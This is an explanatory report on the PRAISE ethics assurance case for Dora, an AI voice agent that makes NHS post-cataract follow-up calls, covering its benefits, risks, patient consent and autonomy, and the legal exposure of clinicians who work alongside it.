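# The ethics assurance case for Dora, an AI voice agent that makes clinical follow-up calls

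## Dora and the ethics argument applied to it

The British company Ufonia makes Dora, an automated voice agent that phones hospital patients after procedures such as cataract surgery, asks how they are recovering and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. In 2023 Dora became the first real system to go through PRAISE, a University of York method for arguing that the use of an AI system is ethically acceptable. Kaas, Porter and colleagues presented the interim results in *Ethics in conversation* (2023) at the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, held in Edinburgh that July. Three of the six authors, Marten Kaas, Zoe Porter and Ibrahim Habli, worked at York. The other three, Ernest Lim, Aisling Higham and Sarah Khavandi, worked at Ufonia and so were assessing their own employer's product.

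Kaas studied philosophy and biology at McMaster University in Canada and took a doctorate in the philosophy of AI at University College Cork, according to *Marten Kaas*, a profile by Science of Intelligence, the Berlin research centre he later joined. At York he worked on transparency, and he wrote the discussion of it in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out PRAISE.

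### A call from Dora in 2023

Demand on the NHS, Britain's public health service, exceeds what its staff can meet, and clinicians spend much of their time on routine conversations. Ufonia's *Automating routine clinical conversations with Dora* describes the company's aim as freeing them from repetitive work in "high volume and low complexity pathways". A pathway is the set course of appointments and checks for patients with one condition. Hospitals use Dora most in the cataract pathway, where a surgeon replaces a clouded lens and somebody must later check that the eye is healing. NHS England's *Using Artificial Intelligence enabled technology to telephone patients* reports that Dora also contacted 2,249 people in Leicester on the waiting lists for orthopaedic and spinal surgery over four months, and that 11% of them could potentially come off the list.

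Kaas and colleagues describe the steps around a call. Before a hospital's first call, approvals for data handling and clinical safety must be in place, and the clinical team agrees a standard operating procedure. Administrative staff then book patients into a Dora clinic as they would with a doctor. The hospital sends Ufonia the list, by email or through a link between their computer systems, and Dora rings each patient on a landline or mobile.

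While the patient talks, commercial speech-recognition services turn the speech into text. Purpose-built software from Ufonia classifies the text by entity (a thing the patient mentions, such as a red eye) and by intent (what the patient is doing, such as answering yes or asking to hear the question again). A machine-learning model trained on complete conversations then supplies the reply from modular dialogue, which lets the call follow the patient's answers while staying close to prepared material. Another commercial service turns the reply into speech.

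After the calls, Ufonia checks their quality and sends the outcomes to the hospital, by email or directly into the electronic record. For some kinds of conversation, a clinician reviews every outcome and arranges a consultation for each patient in whom Dora has detected a possible problem. For the other kinds, presumably, a clinician may never see the results of patients whom Dora clears.

### Regulation, and what it left out

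Dora was regulated as a low-risk product, a Class 1 medical device in the category of clinical management support software. It carried the UKCA mark, which is the maker's declaration that a product meets British requirements. Makers can generally put their own products in this class. For example, the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, a 2026 British government document, describes TORTUS, another company's tool for transcribing consultations, as "currently self-declared as a Class I medical device". Most hospitals that used Dora also had to work under two NHS England standards. DCB0129 helps makers of health software show that their product is clinically safe, and DCB0160 helps hospitals show that their own use of the product is clinically safe.

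Dora met these requirements, and in early results its recommendations mostly agreed with an eye specialist's. Kaas and colleagues still thought that much remained unsettled. People tend to defer to what an AI system suggests. The workings of such systems are hard to understand, they change with every update, and existing guidance had not dealt well with how to monitor them once they were in wide use. Companies also gain by being first to market. Makers had to show that a product was safe enough, but emerging regulation generally did not require evidence that it benefited anyone.

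The authors imagine a diagnostic system that is perfectly effective, explainable, unbiased and good value for money, with robust long-term follow-up data, and ask whether it would be acceptable to deploy it widely. They answer that these merits, though each may be important, do not add up to a case for deployment, because a system that influences or makes decisions changes how care works. As it stands, this is more an assertion than an argument, since they do not say what would go wrong in the imaginary hospital. The rest of their study partly fills this gap. The listed merits all concern the system or its price, so a hospital could verify every one without establishing who is responsible for mistakes or whether the doctors who work alongside the system had any say in its introduction.

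### Dora since 2023

The Dora that hospitals use now is a different piece of software. It combines large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with deterministic controls, which behave the same way every time. AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026), a conference organiser's write-up of a talk by the Ufonia engineer Jared Joselowitz, describes a demonstration call in which a patient reports blurred near vision after cataract surgery. Dora asks when the blur began, predicts that it will improve rapidly over the first few days and, when the patient asks about swimming, advises against it for a month. Kaas and colleagues had described a system that gathered symptoms and decided who needed a clinician. A system that gives medical advice may invent an answer, a hazard that hardly arises with prepared dialogue.

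Ufonia has built tests for this. *ASTRID* (He, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposed automatic measures for clinical answers that a language model bases on retrieved documents: whether the retrieved text is relevant, whether the answer stays faithful to it, and whether the model refuses questions it should refuse. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025), which Higham and Habli also co-wrote, tests whole conversations. One language model plays the patient, and another reads the transcript and flags hazards from a list that clinicians helped to draw up. On 240 synthetic transcripts, 160 of them deliberately hazardous, the best judging model missed almost none of the hazards (sensitivity 0.999). This result measures how well the judge detects hazards and is little evidence of how real patients fare. Joselowitz treats simulation as a check to pass before supervised trials with patients. Newcastle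 University's *Educating Dora* (2026) describes how two of its researchers, Adam Brandt and Spencer Hazel, worked on the manner of the calls, using the close study of human conversation to help Dora "sound right".

Use of Dora has also grown, although the available counts mix calls, consultations and "interactions", and most of them probably come from Ufonia, the company behind it. Twelve NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had commissioned Dora by the time of the ethics study. When the University of York announced a trial with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London of a version that speaks ten more languages, it put the total at over 60,000 appointments. SBRI Healthcare, a funding programme for NHS innovation, later counted 75,000 consultations across 16 trusts. By April 2026, according to AI Engineer's profile of the company, Ufonia was reporting more than 165,000 patient interactions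 across more than 22 NHS organisations. The figures in Joselowitz's talk were about 200,000 calls at 20 British hospitals, two live clinics in the United States, and contracts to reach a million patients over the following two years.

### Assurance cases and Goal Structuring Notation

Safety engineers write down why they believe a system is safe, in a form that others can challenge, and PRAISE adopts this practice. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system has a stated property, usually safety, in a stated context. Porter and colleagues trace the practice partly to disasters. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led the British offshore industry to adopt safety cases formally. The car industry adopted them because its systems were growing more complex, and its standard ISO 26262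 requires them.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which York researchers developed in the 1990s, is a way of drawing an assurance case. It builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. The diagram is a tree with a "goal" at the top, which is a claim, for example that an aircraft is acceptably safe to fly. A "strategy" explains how the claim breaks down into sub-claims, which may break down further. Each branch ends in a "solution", a pointer to a piece of evidence such as a test report. Context boxes at the side state what the system is, where it runs and what the important words mean. A reader who doubts the top claim can look for the box where the argument seems weak. The support is always defeasible, meaning that later evidence can overturn a claim that earlier evidence justified.

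Many systems raise the same questions, so engineers also write argument patterns, which are reusable templates for building individual assurance cases. One such pattern is PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance. It uses the four principles familiar from medical ethics (do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, be just), supported by transparency. Porter and colleagues applied it only to an imaginary fleet of robot taxis and said the next step was to apply it to real cases.

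### How PRAISE works

The top claim is that using the system for its stated purpose, in its stated setting, will be ethically acceptable. Whoever fills in the template has to describe the purpose, manner of use, system and setting, and the claim applies only to what they describe. An argument about the 2023 version of Dora, which used modular dialogue, therefore does not automatically cover a version that answers medical questions with a language model.

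The use of a system is "ethically acceptable" if affected stakeholders "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Affected stakeholders are the groups that the system benefits or puts at risk. For Dora, they are patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and Ufonia. The test comes from contractualism, a family of moral and political theories on which an arrangement is justified when free people of equal standing could agree to it. In T. M. Scanlon's version, everyone is assumed to be looking for terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject, and an arrangement is justified if no one would have reasonable grounds to refuse it. John Rawls instead imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Porter and colleagues admit that both versions rely on fictions, but they prefer Scanlon's for practical use because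 people in a meeting can more easily hold to a shared aim than pretend not to know who they are.

The claim concerns reasonable objections, so a patient who simply dislikes talking to machines has not refuted it. High satisfaction scores do not establish it, since people put up with arrangements that treat them unfairly. Nor is it enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms. If Dora saved hospitals money but left one group of junior doctors with all the legal risk, those doctors could reasonably object, and the claim would fail however large the savings.

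Directly beneath the top claim stands the justice argument, and it draws on three others that a team would normally complete first.

In the benefit argument, the team claims that using the system benefits each group identified as a beneficiary. For every benefit, the team must say what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to that group, and show that somebody will monitor it for as long as the system is in use. Claims about likelihood and monitoring need empirical evidence. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The team records the results in a table called the benefits matrix.

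The harm argument has much the same structure. The team must identify each hazard's kind, likelihood and severity, and plan how to monitor it. Hazards include distress, loss of privacy, discrimination and financial loss as well as physical injury. The claim is only that the system causes no *unjustified* harm. Some residual risk, the risk that remains after a team has managed it, may be tolerable because it is small or because the people who bear it also benefit. A second matrix records the residual risk.

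The third argument concerns human autonomy, people's capacity to live and act by their own reasons. It covers only the people closest to the system, who in Dora's case are patients and frontline clinicians. Four of its claims are about rational control: the system should not unduly nudge people, should not deceive them, should respond to features of the world that they would consider relevant, and should operate with their informed consent. A fifth is about physical control, the power to step in or stop the system when it malfunctions. Porter and colleagues do not specify what makes a constraint "undue", and this gap mattered a great deal for Dora. The remaining constraints are recorded in a third matrix.

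Once the three matrices are complete, the justice argument uses them together to assess whether benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy are distributed equitably across the groups, given the disadvantages that some of them already have. This involves ruling out problematic role combinations (the simplest is a group that bears risk and gets no benefit) and checking for inequalities that the system would entrench. The argument ends with a joint deliberation about what to adjust. Keeping the matrices separate until this point prevents a gain for hospitals from offsetting a loss for patients before anyone has seen who loses.

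Transparency, Kaas's part, has no matrix. It covers whether people can see what was decided about the system and why, and whether they can see what happens inside it. The standard comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which are to give the right amount of information, make it true, keep it relevant, and make it easy to follow. Porter and colleagues treat transparency as a support rather than a fifth core principle because its value depends on what it does for the four core principles. A developer can hide a bad decision in too much information, and openness can damage security. In the Dora study, this part of the argument meant stating hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that Dora's consistency will improve patients' health.

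The template leaves out responsibility. Porter and colleagues judged it too complex, particularly in law, and imagined a separate argument that could one day connect to this one. They do respond to Munn, a critic who calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They answer the charge of meaninglessness well, because PRAISE defines its terms and includes a place for trade-offs. Their only answer to the charge of toothlessness is the hope that regulators will adopt such frameworks. Nothing in PRAISE compels a company to use it or act on its conclusions, and Dora was already in routine use when the team applied PRAISE to it.

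### One branch worked through: convenience for patients

The body of the Dora paper summarizes the team's conclusions but contains no completed GSN argument. The branch below is therefore an illustration that combines the PRAISE template with published evidence about Dora. Its top claim is that Dora's use benefits patients by being convenient.

Kaas and colleagues class convenience as a practical benefit, separate from benefits to physical health, psychological well-being and patients' finances. The benefit is practical because the patient answers an ordinary telephone and needs no app or other digital technology.

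*Likelihood.* The evidence that Dora is convenient comes from a study led by Khavandi of 170 patients, with a mean age of 76, who had had uncomplicated cataract surgery. When asked how likely they were to recommend Dora, 56% answered 9 or 10 out of 10, and Khavandi and colleagues report that patients valued its convenience and availability. Kaas and colleagues consider the claim well supported. It probably is for patients like these, but willingness to recommend a service is only a rough measure of convenience, and Khavandi, Lim and Higham worked on both the patient study and Kaas and colleagues' study.

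The branch is weakest on importance. Porter and colleagues say that how to measure the importance of a benefit is an open question, and they suggest consulting the people concerned. The interim results include no separate measure of how much convenience matters to Dora's patients. The benefit depends largely on what the Dora call replaces. A patient who would otherwise have travelled to an eye clinic saves a journey, but one who would have had a call from a nurse saves little, and Kaas and colleagues themselves describe Dora as a like-for-like replacement for routine clinical calls.

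*Monitoring.* The template calls for evidence that the benefit lasts. According to AI Engineer, Ufonia had over 110,000 satisfaction responses by April 2026 and uses them in continuing evaluation. If each came from a separate call, about two-thirds of interactions produced a response, which is a high rate for a survey. The people who didn't respond may include those who found the call least convenient. The responses may also span more than one version of Dora, so a team would have to separate them by version before using them to support a claim about the current one.

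The benefits matrix would then include a practical benefit for patients. The entry would describe the benefit as likely for those who can manage the call, its importance as unmeasured, and monitoring as in place.

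## What the study found for patients

Kaas and colleagues identified four kinds of benefit and four kinds of risk for patients. Dora may improve physical health by giving everyone the same reliable check after surgery, and it may help some patients psychologically. It is also convenient and saves patients the cost of travel. The risks are that Dora may miss a complication or confuse one patient with another, that patients cannot always express themselves fully to it, that it may serve some groups worse than others, and that using it involves sharing sensitive information. The team thought that many of the benefits were likely and that many of the risks to patients were managed well enough. The evidence for these judgements is much better for some benefits and risks than for others.

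### Physical health and missed complications

The main evidence on physical health came from a trial whose results were still unpublished in 2023. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024) reported it in full in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*. Between September 2021 and January 2022 they recruited patients in London and Oxford who were having routine cataract surgery. Dora phoned each patient about three to four weeks after the operation and asked about redness, pain, vision, new floaters and flashing lights. An ophthalmologist listened live and, without seeing Dora's decision, judged whether the patient needed further review. The analysis covered 202 patients, and Dora and the ophthalmologist both reached a decision for 195 of them.

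| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge |
|---|---|---|
| **Dora: review** | 60 | 18 |
| **Dora: discharge** | 4 | 113 |

Dora picked out 60 of the 64 patients who needed review, a sensitivity of 94%. It cleared 113 of the 131 patients who did not need review, a specificity of 86%. Because only 64 patients needed review, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 85% and 98%.

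The four patients in the bottom left of the table are the most concerning, since in ordinary use they might have gone unchecked. A clinician rang them back and found that none needed further review. Most disagreements arose because Dora misheard or misunderstood an answer, particularly a mixed one such as "no, yes". Dora did worst on vision, where it caught only two-thirds of the problems the ophthalmologists recognised. The researchers suspected that a yes-or-no question didn't suit what patients wanted to describe, and Ufonia has since changed this part of the call.

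The two ophthalmologists were Higham and Lim, the Ufonia employees who also co-wrote the ethics study. They could not see Dora's decisions, which removes the most obvious source of bias, but a second opinion from outside the company would have made the comparison stronger. They also heard the same conversation as Dora, so like Dora they could not detect a problem that the patient hadn't noticed. Of the 117 patients whom Dora cleared, 11 later had an unexpected change in their treatment or follow-up, and the ophthalmologist had cleared all 11 too. Planned visits led to such changes for 7 of 37 patients in London, where the hospital saw everyone again, but for only 3 of 80 in Oxford, where the hospital saw about half. Most of these patients had mild inflammation that doctors often leave untreated. Still, the number of problems found clearly depends on how many patients the hospital examines.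 No patient in the trial developed a detached retina or an infection inside the eye, so the trial cannot show whether Dora would catch either.

Kaas and colleagues also cited a review of 1,015 consecutive calls in routine use. Of these, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 then needed no appointment with a clinician (60% of completed calls, but about 44% of all calls). This figure measures how much work Dora saved, not whether the 445 patients were well.

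*Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (2026), by Higham, Sideri and colleagues, did follow patients up after calls made in 2022 and 2023 in Oxford and Buckinghamshire. They had presented the work at the same 2023 conference as the 1,015-call review, so the two sets of calls probably overlap. Of 1,580 eligible patients, 1,213 completed the call and Dora's process cleared 767. Four of the 767 (0.5%) had an unexpected change in their care within two weeks. The abstract gives 0.3%, apparently because it counts only the two who turned up without an appointment. Over three months, at least 12 had an unplanned visit that led to a change in their care.

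These numbers are low, but the hospitals examined only 81 of the 767 patients in person during those three months, and patients who went elsewhere would not appear in the records. One of the four had a fragment of lens left in the eye. Dora had flagged this patient's call as a potential concern, but a human quality checker at Ufonia had overruled the flag.

Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, tested a Dutch version of Dora on 105 patients. The comparison was stricter than the British trial's because the clinic examined every patient. At four weeks, Dora missed four people who needed a change in their care. Three had no symptoms, only inflammation that a doctor could see through a microscope. The clinician who listened to the recordings also missed all four, so this looks like a limit of telephone follow-up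 in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, accordingly treats the British trial as the strongest evidence of its kind but not as grounds for replacing ordinary visits everywhere.

Any effect Dora has on patients' health depends on what follow-up they had before. In Buckinghamshire every patient used to get a call from a nurse or doctor, so Dora replaced a human check. In Oxford about two-thirds of patients had gone home with no planned hospital follow-up, so for many of them Dora added a check. Kaas and colleagues list a comparison with the safety of human calls as future work. Without that comparison, the claimed benefit to physical health rests largely on the assumption that a more consistent check leads to better outcomes.

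### Talking to a machine

Patients mostly liked the calls. In Khavandi's acceptability survey, the median score for willingness to recommend Dora was 9 out of 10. Those calls took place in 2021, and an ophthalmologist supervised each one in real time, according to *AI-Enabled Postoperative Follow-up Calls*, an article from ESCRS, the European society of cataract surgeons. The median was also 9 for the routine calls that Higham and colleagues studied, which had no such supervision. Dutch patients were less enthusiastic. The share of patients who scored 9 or 10 exceeded the share who scored 6 or below by 47 percentage points for the routine British calls and about 13 for the Dutch ones. Wanten and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the Dutch speech software was less fluent and that their patients could compare Dora directly with a clinician.

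Kaas and colleagues had one psychological benefit in mind, relief from prejudice, since some patients had said that Dora takes human bias out of the conversation. Interviews with 20 participants in the British trial suggest a related benefit, as some said that Dora gave them time to think without worrying about holding up a busy doctor or looking stupid.

The same interviews contain the best evidence of psychological risk. Many participants found Dora impersonal, and one described feeling "a bit remote and lonely talking to a machine". About half were concerned about its use for patients with complications. They feared that closed questions would not capture the full picture, and several wanted a second step in which anyone with a concern could speak to a person. An autistic participant "was extremely distressed by the whole experience", partly because they had no chance to ask questions.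 Only one interviewee firmly refused to use Dora again. People were generally content to talk to Dora when nothing was wrong, which is a problem because the calls are meant to identify patients who need further care.

### Bias and data security

Kaas and colleagues identified two possible sources of bias. Dora's language processing builds on a pre-trained model, which may work better for some speakers than others, and staff use their own judgement when choosing patients for Dora.

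Higham and colleagues reported no evidence of digital inequality, but they tested whether patients in different groups answered and completed the call, not whether Dora understood them. Their sample was also 84% white. Among eligible patients, 78% of white patients completed the call, compared with 63% of the 64 Asian patients. The researchers' test across all ethnic groups found no significant difference. In a simple test of these two groups alone, chance would produce a gap this wide roughly 1 time in 200, although that figure is weaker evidence when the widest gap is picked out after seeing the data. Much of the gap came from unanswered calls, so poor speech recognition cannot fully explain it.

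The two hospitals listed only 39% of their cataract patients for Dora. Nobody systematically recorded why surgeons chose some patients and not others, so no one can check those choices for bias.

As evidence of data security, the team cited a failure modes and effects analysis that Ufonia had completed and the NHS clinical safety standards that hospitals had to meet. In such an analysis, engineers go through a process step by step and ask how each step could go wrong. This evidence is relevant to data handling and physical safety, but it does little to show that the psychological risk or bias was managed. The verdict that many of the risks were "sufficiently managed" therefore has support for about half the risks listed. None of the published evidence gives a rate at which Dora confuses one patient with another.

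### Five tests of human autonomy

Kaas and colleagues reached their verdicts on PRAISE's five autonomy tests by deliberating among themselves, and they cited no studies of patients for any of them. Later evidence is relevant to some of the tests.

The researchers concluded that Dora does nudge patients to some degree, because people may change how they speak to it, and some groups seem to do so more than others. The trial interviews support this, as participants described trying to give simple answers so as not to confuse Dora. It's less clear that this nudge is a fault. Under PRAISE, a nudge is objectionable if it steers people towards behaviour they would not rationally endorse, and a patient who wants a machine to understand may be happy to speak plainly. The nudge does harm when a simplified answer leaves out a symptom, and the weak result on vision problems suggests that this sometimes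 happened.

The team also concluded, through deliberation alone, that Dora does not deceive or misinform patients. Testing this would require asking patients whether they had realised they were talking to a machine and whether they knew who, if anyone, would read the result. The trial cannot provide this evidence, because research nurses had obtained informed consent from every participant beforehand.

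The claim that Dora acts on relevant reasons is easier to check, since it concerns the design. Dora bases its recommendation on recognised symptoms of problems after cataract surgery. Patients may consider other things relevant too, and users of the first version complained that they couldn't ask questions or expand on their answers. The version that Higham and colleagues studied let patients ask questions and treated any it couldn't answer as a potential concern.

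The team considered patients' ability to give informed consent "limited". It considered their ability to intervene sufficient because anyone can hang up, but hanging up doesn't bring a clinician to the phone. In the trial, the supervising ophthalmologist could take over at any moment, but this isn't the case in routine calls.

### Consent by staying on the line

Kaas and colleagues suggest that patients implicitly consent by accepting the call and continuing with it. They add that NHS patients can often opt out of a treatment or pathway but cannot always opt in, so the limits on choice with Dora are perhaps not an undue constraint.

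A patient who rolls up a sleeve for a blood test gives implied consent, knowing what is about to happen and that they can refuse without losing the appointment. A patient who answers Dora's call may not know whether a human call is available instead, and may lose follow-up care by refusing. Higham and colleagues write that the two hospitals treated an unanswered Dora call much like a missed clinic appointment, and that staff discharged most of these patients after looking at their notes. (Elsewhere they write that clinicians contacted these patients.) Someone who hangs up partway may fare better, since the costings in the British trial were based on a clinician calling back after every incomplete call. Unless patients know all this, staying on the line may show only that they want their eye checked.

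The appeal to normal NHS practice is weaker still. It shows that Dora constrains patients no more than many other arrangements do, but under PRAISE the question is whether patients could reasonably reject the arrangement, and a common constraint can still be a bad one. The team itself proposes giving some patients the choice of a human call, which suggests that opting out was not as easy as the argument requires.

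In June 2026 the MHRA, the British regulator of medical devices, published research on public attitudes carried out for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Researchers found that people strongly preferred to be told when AI is in use, especially where the risks are higher. A survey of 2,214 British adults in December 2025 found that removing human oversight made every use of AI less acceptable, and that people were least comfortable with AI in triage and prioritisation, which is close to what Dora does. In separate workshops, 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities asked for plain-language information and to be able to opt out and speak to a person. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the September announcement of the Commission's recommendations, listed transparency about when and how AI is used in someone's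 care among the conditions of public support.

These findings concern AI in general. Few if any of the respondents can have spoken to Dora, and people who have tend to rate it well. A common wish is also not necessarily a reasonable objection, but it matters how hard the wish is to meet. Telling patients beforehand that an AI system will phone them takes a line in a discharge leaflet, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a hospital not to do it. Offering a human alternative takes up clinicians' time, so the team's argument that the health service is stretched is stronger there.

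### Patients whom Dora serves poorly

Kaas and colleagues say that Dora may disadvantage people whose first language is not English, people with cognitive impairments or more complicated needs, and people who are uncomfortable on the phone. They warn that these patients may receive substandard care, or feel that they do.

The studies of Dora mostly left out patients with cognitive difficulties, impaired hearing or less than fluent English. The British trial excluded all three groups. It failed to recruit 542 suitable patients, 60 of them (11%) for one of those reasons. In routine use in Oxford and Buckinghamshire, only about 2% of patients listed for Dora were ineligible because of language, hearing or cognition, but clinicians had already filtered the list.

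The team replies that patients who can't have a Dora call may still benefit, because Dora frees clinicians to see them. In one cataract pathway, average follow-up time went from 6 weeks to "a target of 3-4 weeks" after Dora was introduced. This compares a measured average with a target. The comparison also doesn't separate patients who had a Dora call from those who couldn't, and since Dora phones people at around three weeks, those calls could account for much of the improvement. The other patients will benefit only if the hospital uses the freed time for them.

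The team may be too pessimistic about patients whom Dora cannot serve, since they should get a clinician instead, and many patients would prefer that anyway. The worst off are probably those who can get through a call but can't make themselves properly understood. The autistic participant who found the trial call distressing had met all the trial's entry criteria.

Versions in other languages have not yet changed this. About 5.1 million people in England and Wales have a main language other than English, and a trial of Dora in ten languages at Moorfields had not yet started in July 2026. To prepare for it, Sevgi, Ong and colleagues played a recorded Turkish call to seven Turkish speakers in London (*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, 2026). One said of automated calls in English, "I just put the phone down." The group saw advantages in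 a Turkish call, as several relied on their adult children to interpret and some wanted to discuss their health without relatives or an interpreter present. But they wanted the hospital to tell them about the call beforehand and the caller to prove it was genuine, for example by giving their hospital number.

The Dutch study suggests that translation can reduce accuracy. Its version of Dora translated patients' answers into English and its own replies back into Dutch. One week after surgery, it flagged 50 of the 86 patients whom a clinician's own call had cleared. It missed no patients with a problem, but the comparison included only one. The Dutch study, like the British ones, excluded people with significant hearing or cognitive impairments, whom adding a language would not help.

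## What it found for clinicians, hospitals and the developer

Unexpectedly, the study led Kaas and colleagues to think that the nurses and doctors working alongside Dora might be carrying more than their share of the risk. They also admitted that they had considered the risks to clinicians less thoroughly than those to patients, hospitals and Ufonia.

### Benefits that may turn into their opposites

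The team hoped that Dora would give clinicians better data on how patients fare after surgery and more time for work that needs their full training, since they would no longer make routine calls. Having less repetitive work might also make them less likely to burn out.

Each hoped-for benefit came with a risk of the opposite effect. Trainees may lose the chance to practise on routine calls. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner.

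The team had no data on either question from hospitals that use Dora, but studies done for other purposes help a little. The cost analysis by Meinert and colleagues lists who carried out 97 ordinary follow-up appointments at the London hospital that took part in the accuracy trial. Specialist trainees did 3 and fellows did 12, while nurse consultants and associate specialists, who are experienced staff, did 67. Trainees there therefore had little routine follow-up to lose, but the figures come from one hospital during the disruption of Covid, and the appointments were face to face.

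In routine use in Oxford and Buckinghamshire, Dora flagged 446 patients, and the hospitals' policy was for a clinician to call each of them back within 48 hours. Higham and colleagues report that only 75 of the flags (16.8%) were correct. Most of the people clinicians called were therefore probably fine, which makes burnout from handling mostly difficult cases less likely but still left clinicians with a good deal of repetitive work. Higham and colleagues expect Dora to raise fewer false alarms as it improves. Clinicians would then have fewer but harder calls to make, so the risk of burnout from difficult cases may grow.

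Kaas and colleagues called the benefits to clinicians uncertain because they depend on the workplace. If Dora saves a doctor an hour, a manager may let the doctor use it for training or fill it with another routine clinic. Burnout also varies with a person's specialty, temperament, support from colleagues and life outside medicine, and health technology has made it worse in some settings and better in others. To provide the evidence PRAISE requires, researchers would have to follow staff at particular hospitals before and after they started using Dora, and no published study has done this.

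### Who decides, and who can intervene

The decision to adopt Dora is made by the hospital as an organisation. The lead clinician, a manager and representatives of the clinical areas involved usually help to write the operating procedure, but nobody asks each nurse or doctor for consent. Kaas and colleagues also doubted that clinicians in general understand the system well, and clinicians who don't understand it can hardly give informed consent to its use. The researchers could not tell whether Dora nudges clinicians, for instance by changing how they interpret information about a patient.

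Clinicians can intervene at the start, but they are less able to once Dora has the list of patients. In the team's example, Dora can phone all 80 people on a clinic list at the same time. Calls in the accuracy trial averaged about seven and a half minutes, so one clinician would need almost ten hours to listen to 80 of them in turn. To supervise them all live, the hospital would need 80 clinicians, which would defeat the purpose of automating the calls.

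Clinicians still have some control before and after a call. In Oxford and Buckinghamshire, they chose which patients Dora would call and read its summary before discharging anyone. But the summary is a poor safeguard against a misheard answer, because it may contain the same mistake. Ufonia's staff were checking at least 10% of calls at the time, so for many patients the clinician may have been the first person to look at the result.

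### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Kaas and colleagues feared that frontline clinicians could become "moral crumple zones" if Dora failed. Madeleine Clare Elish used this term in a 2019 paper for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term alludes to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force.

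*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes the legal version of the argument. A liability sink is a clinician who absorbs legal liability that would otherwise fall partly on the people who designed, bought and approved the system, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Porter and Habli worked on both papers, so this one develops the worry and is not independent support for it. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's teaching hospitals, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his interests.

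Lawton and colleagues start from the usual arrangement, in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or replaces it. NHS England's guidance reserves the final decision for a healthcare professional. The decision is legally the clinician's, even though she may not know which patients the software works badly for, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgement.

The law also makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. To succeed against a developer, a patient has to identify and prove a defect in the software, which is slow and expensive when nobody can readily explain how the software reached its answer. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main British statute on defective goods. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Her employer can afford to pay and is automatically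 liable for her mistakes, but this "vicarious liability" depends on a finding that she was at fault. She could in theory seek a contribution from the developer, unless the developer has excluded this by contract.

Even without a lawsuit, clinicians involved in an incident that injures a patient can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and some have taken their own lives. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians often cope by learning from what went wrong, which is hard to do when the mistake lies inside a system they can't inspect.

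### Following or overriding a wrong recommendation

Suppose a patient gives a muddled answer about her vision and Dora records that she has no problem. The report says "no concerns identified". A doctor reads it, agrees and discharges the patient, whose sight then gets worse.

If the patient sues, her lawyers will ask whether the doctor should have relied on Dora or used their own judgement. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, lists this among the likely points of dispute. The court would apply the Bolam test, under which a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of fellow doctors would have done the same. A doctor who followed the hospital's procedure and had no warning of a problem would have a decent defence. But NHS Resolution notes that no relevant case has yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools.

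If the doctor distrusts the report and rings the patient, she discovers the problem and nobody comes to harm. But the report gives her no reason to ring this patient rather than the others, and if she rings everyone, the hospital saves little by using Dora.

The clinician can also go wrong by overriding a correct recommendation. She might discharge a flagged patient without calling because she has seen that about five in six of Dora's flags are false alarms. If that flag was right, the record will show that the system raised a concern and she dismissed it. Ufonia's own checker made a similar mistake with the patient who had a fragment of lens left in the eye.

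The doctor's legal position is better than the phrase "liability sink" suggests. NHS Resolution expects patients to claim against the NHS organisation far more often than against the developer, and its indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI, so the doctor would not normally pay damages herself. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues guidance on how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test still applies and NHS trusts that use AI keep a non-delegable duty of care. A trust still owes the patient that duty when it hands the task to somebody else, which may let patients claim without having to blame one doctor.

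The hospital therefore bears most of the financial liability, but the doctor still risks an investigation, a finding of fault and the distress of having discharged someone who needed help. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to check AI results before acting on them and to record why they followed or overrode a recommendation. Doing so would help in court, but it takes time, and a doctor who has only Dora's summary can't check very much.

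### The comparison with ordinary protocols

Kaas and colleagues raise an objection to their own concern that Dora may constrain clinicians unduly. They note that departments, regions and national bodies in a public health service set many of the procedures clinicians follow, and that individual clinicians have little chance to refuse them. Dora may be one more such procedure, and the team leaves open whether the constraint it imposes is undue.

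The objection is a good answer to the complaint about consent, because clinicians are employees and a hospital could not run if every nurse could veto its booking system. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about responsibility. A doctor who follows a written protocol can usually read it, examine the patient and depart from it for a stated reason, but she does not hear Dora carry out its procedure.

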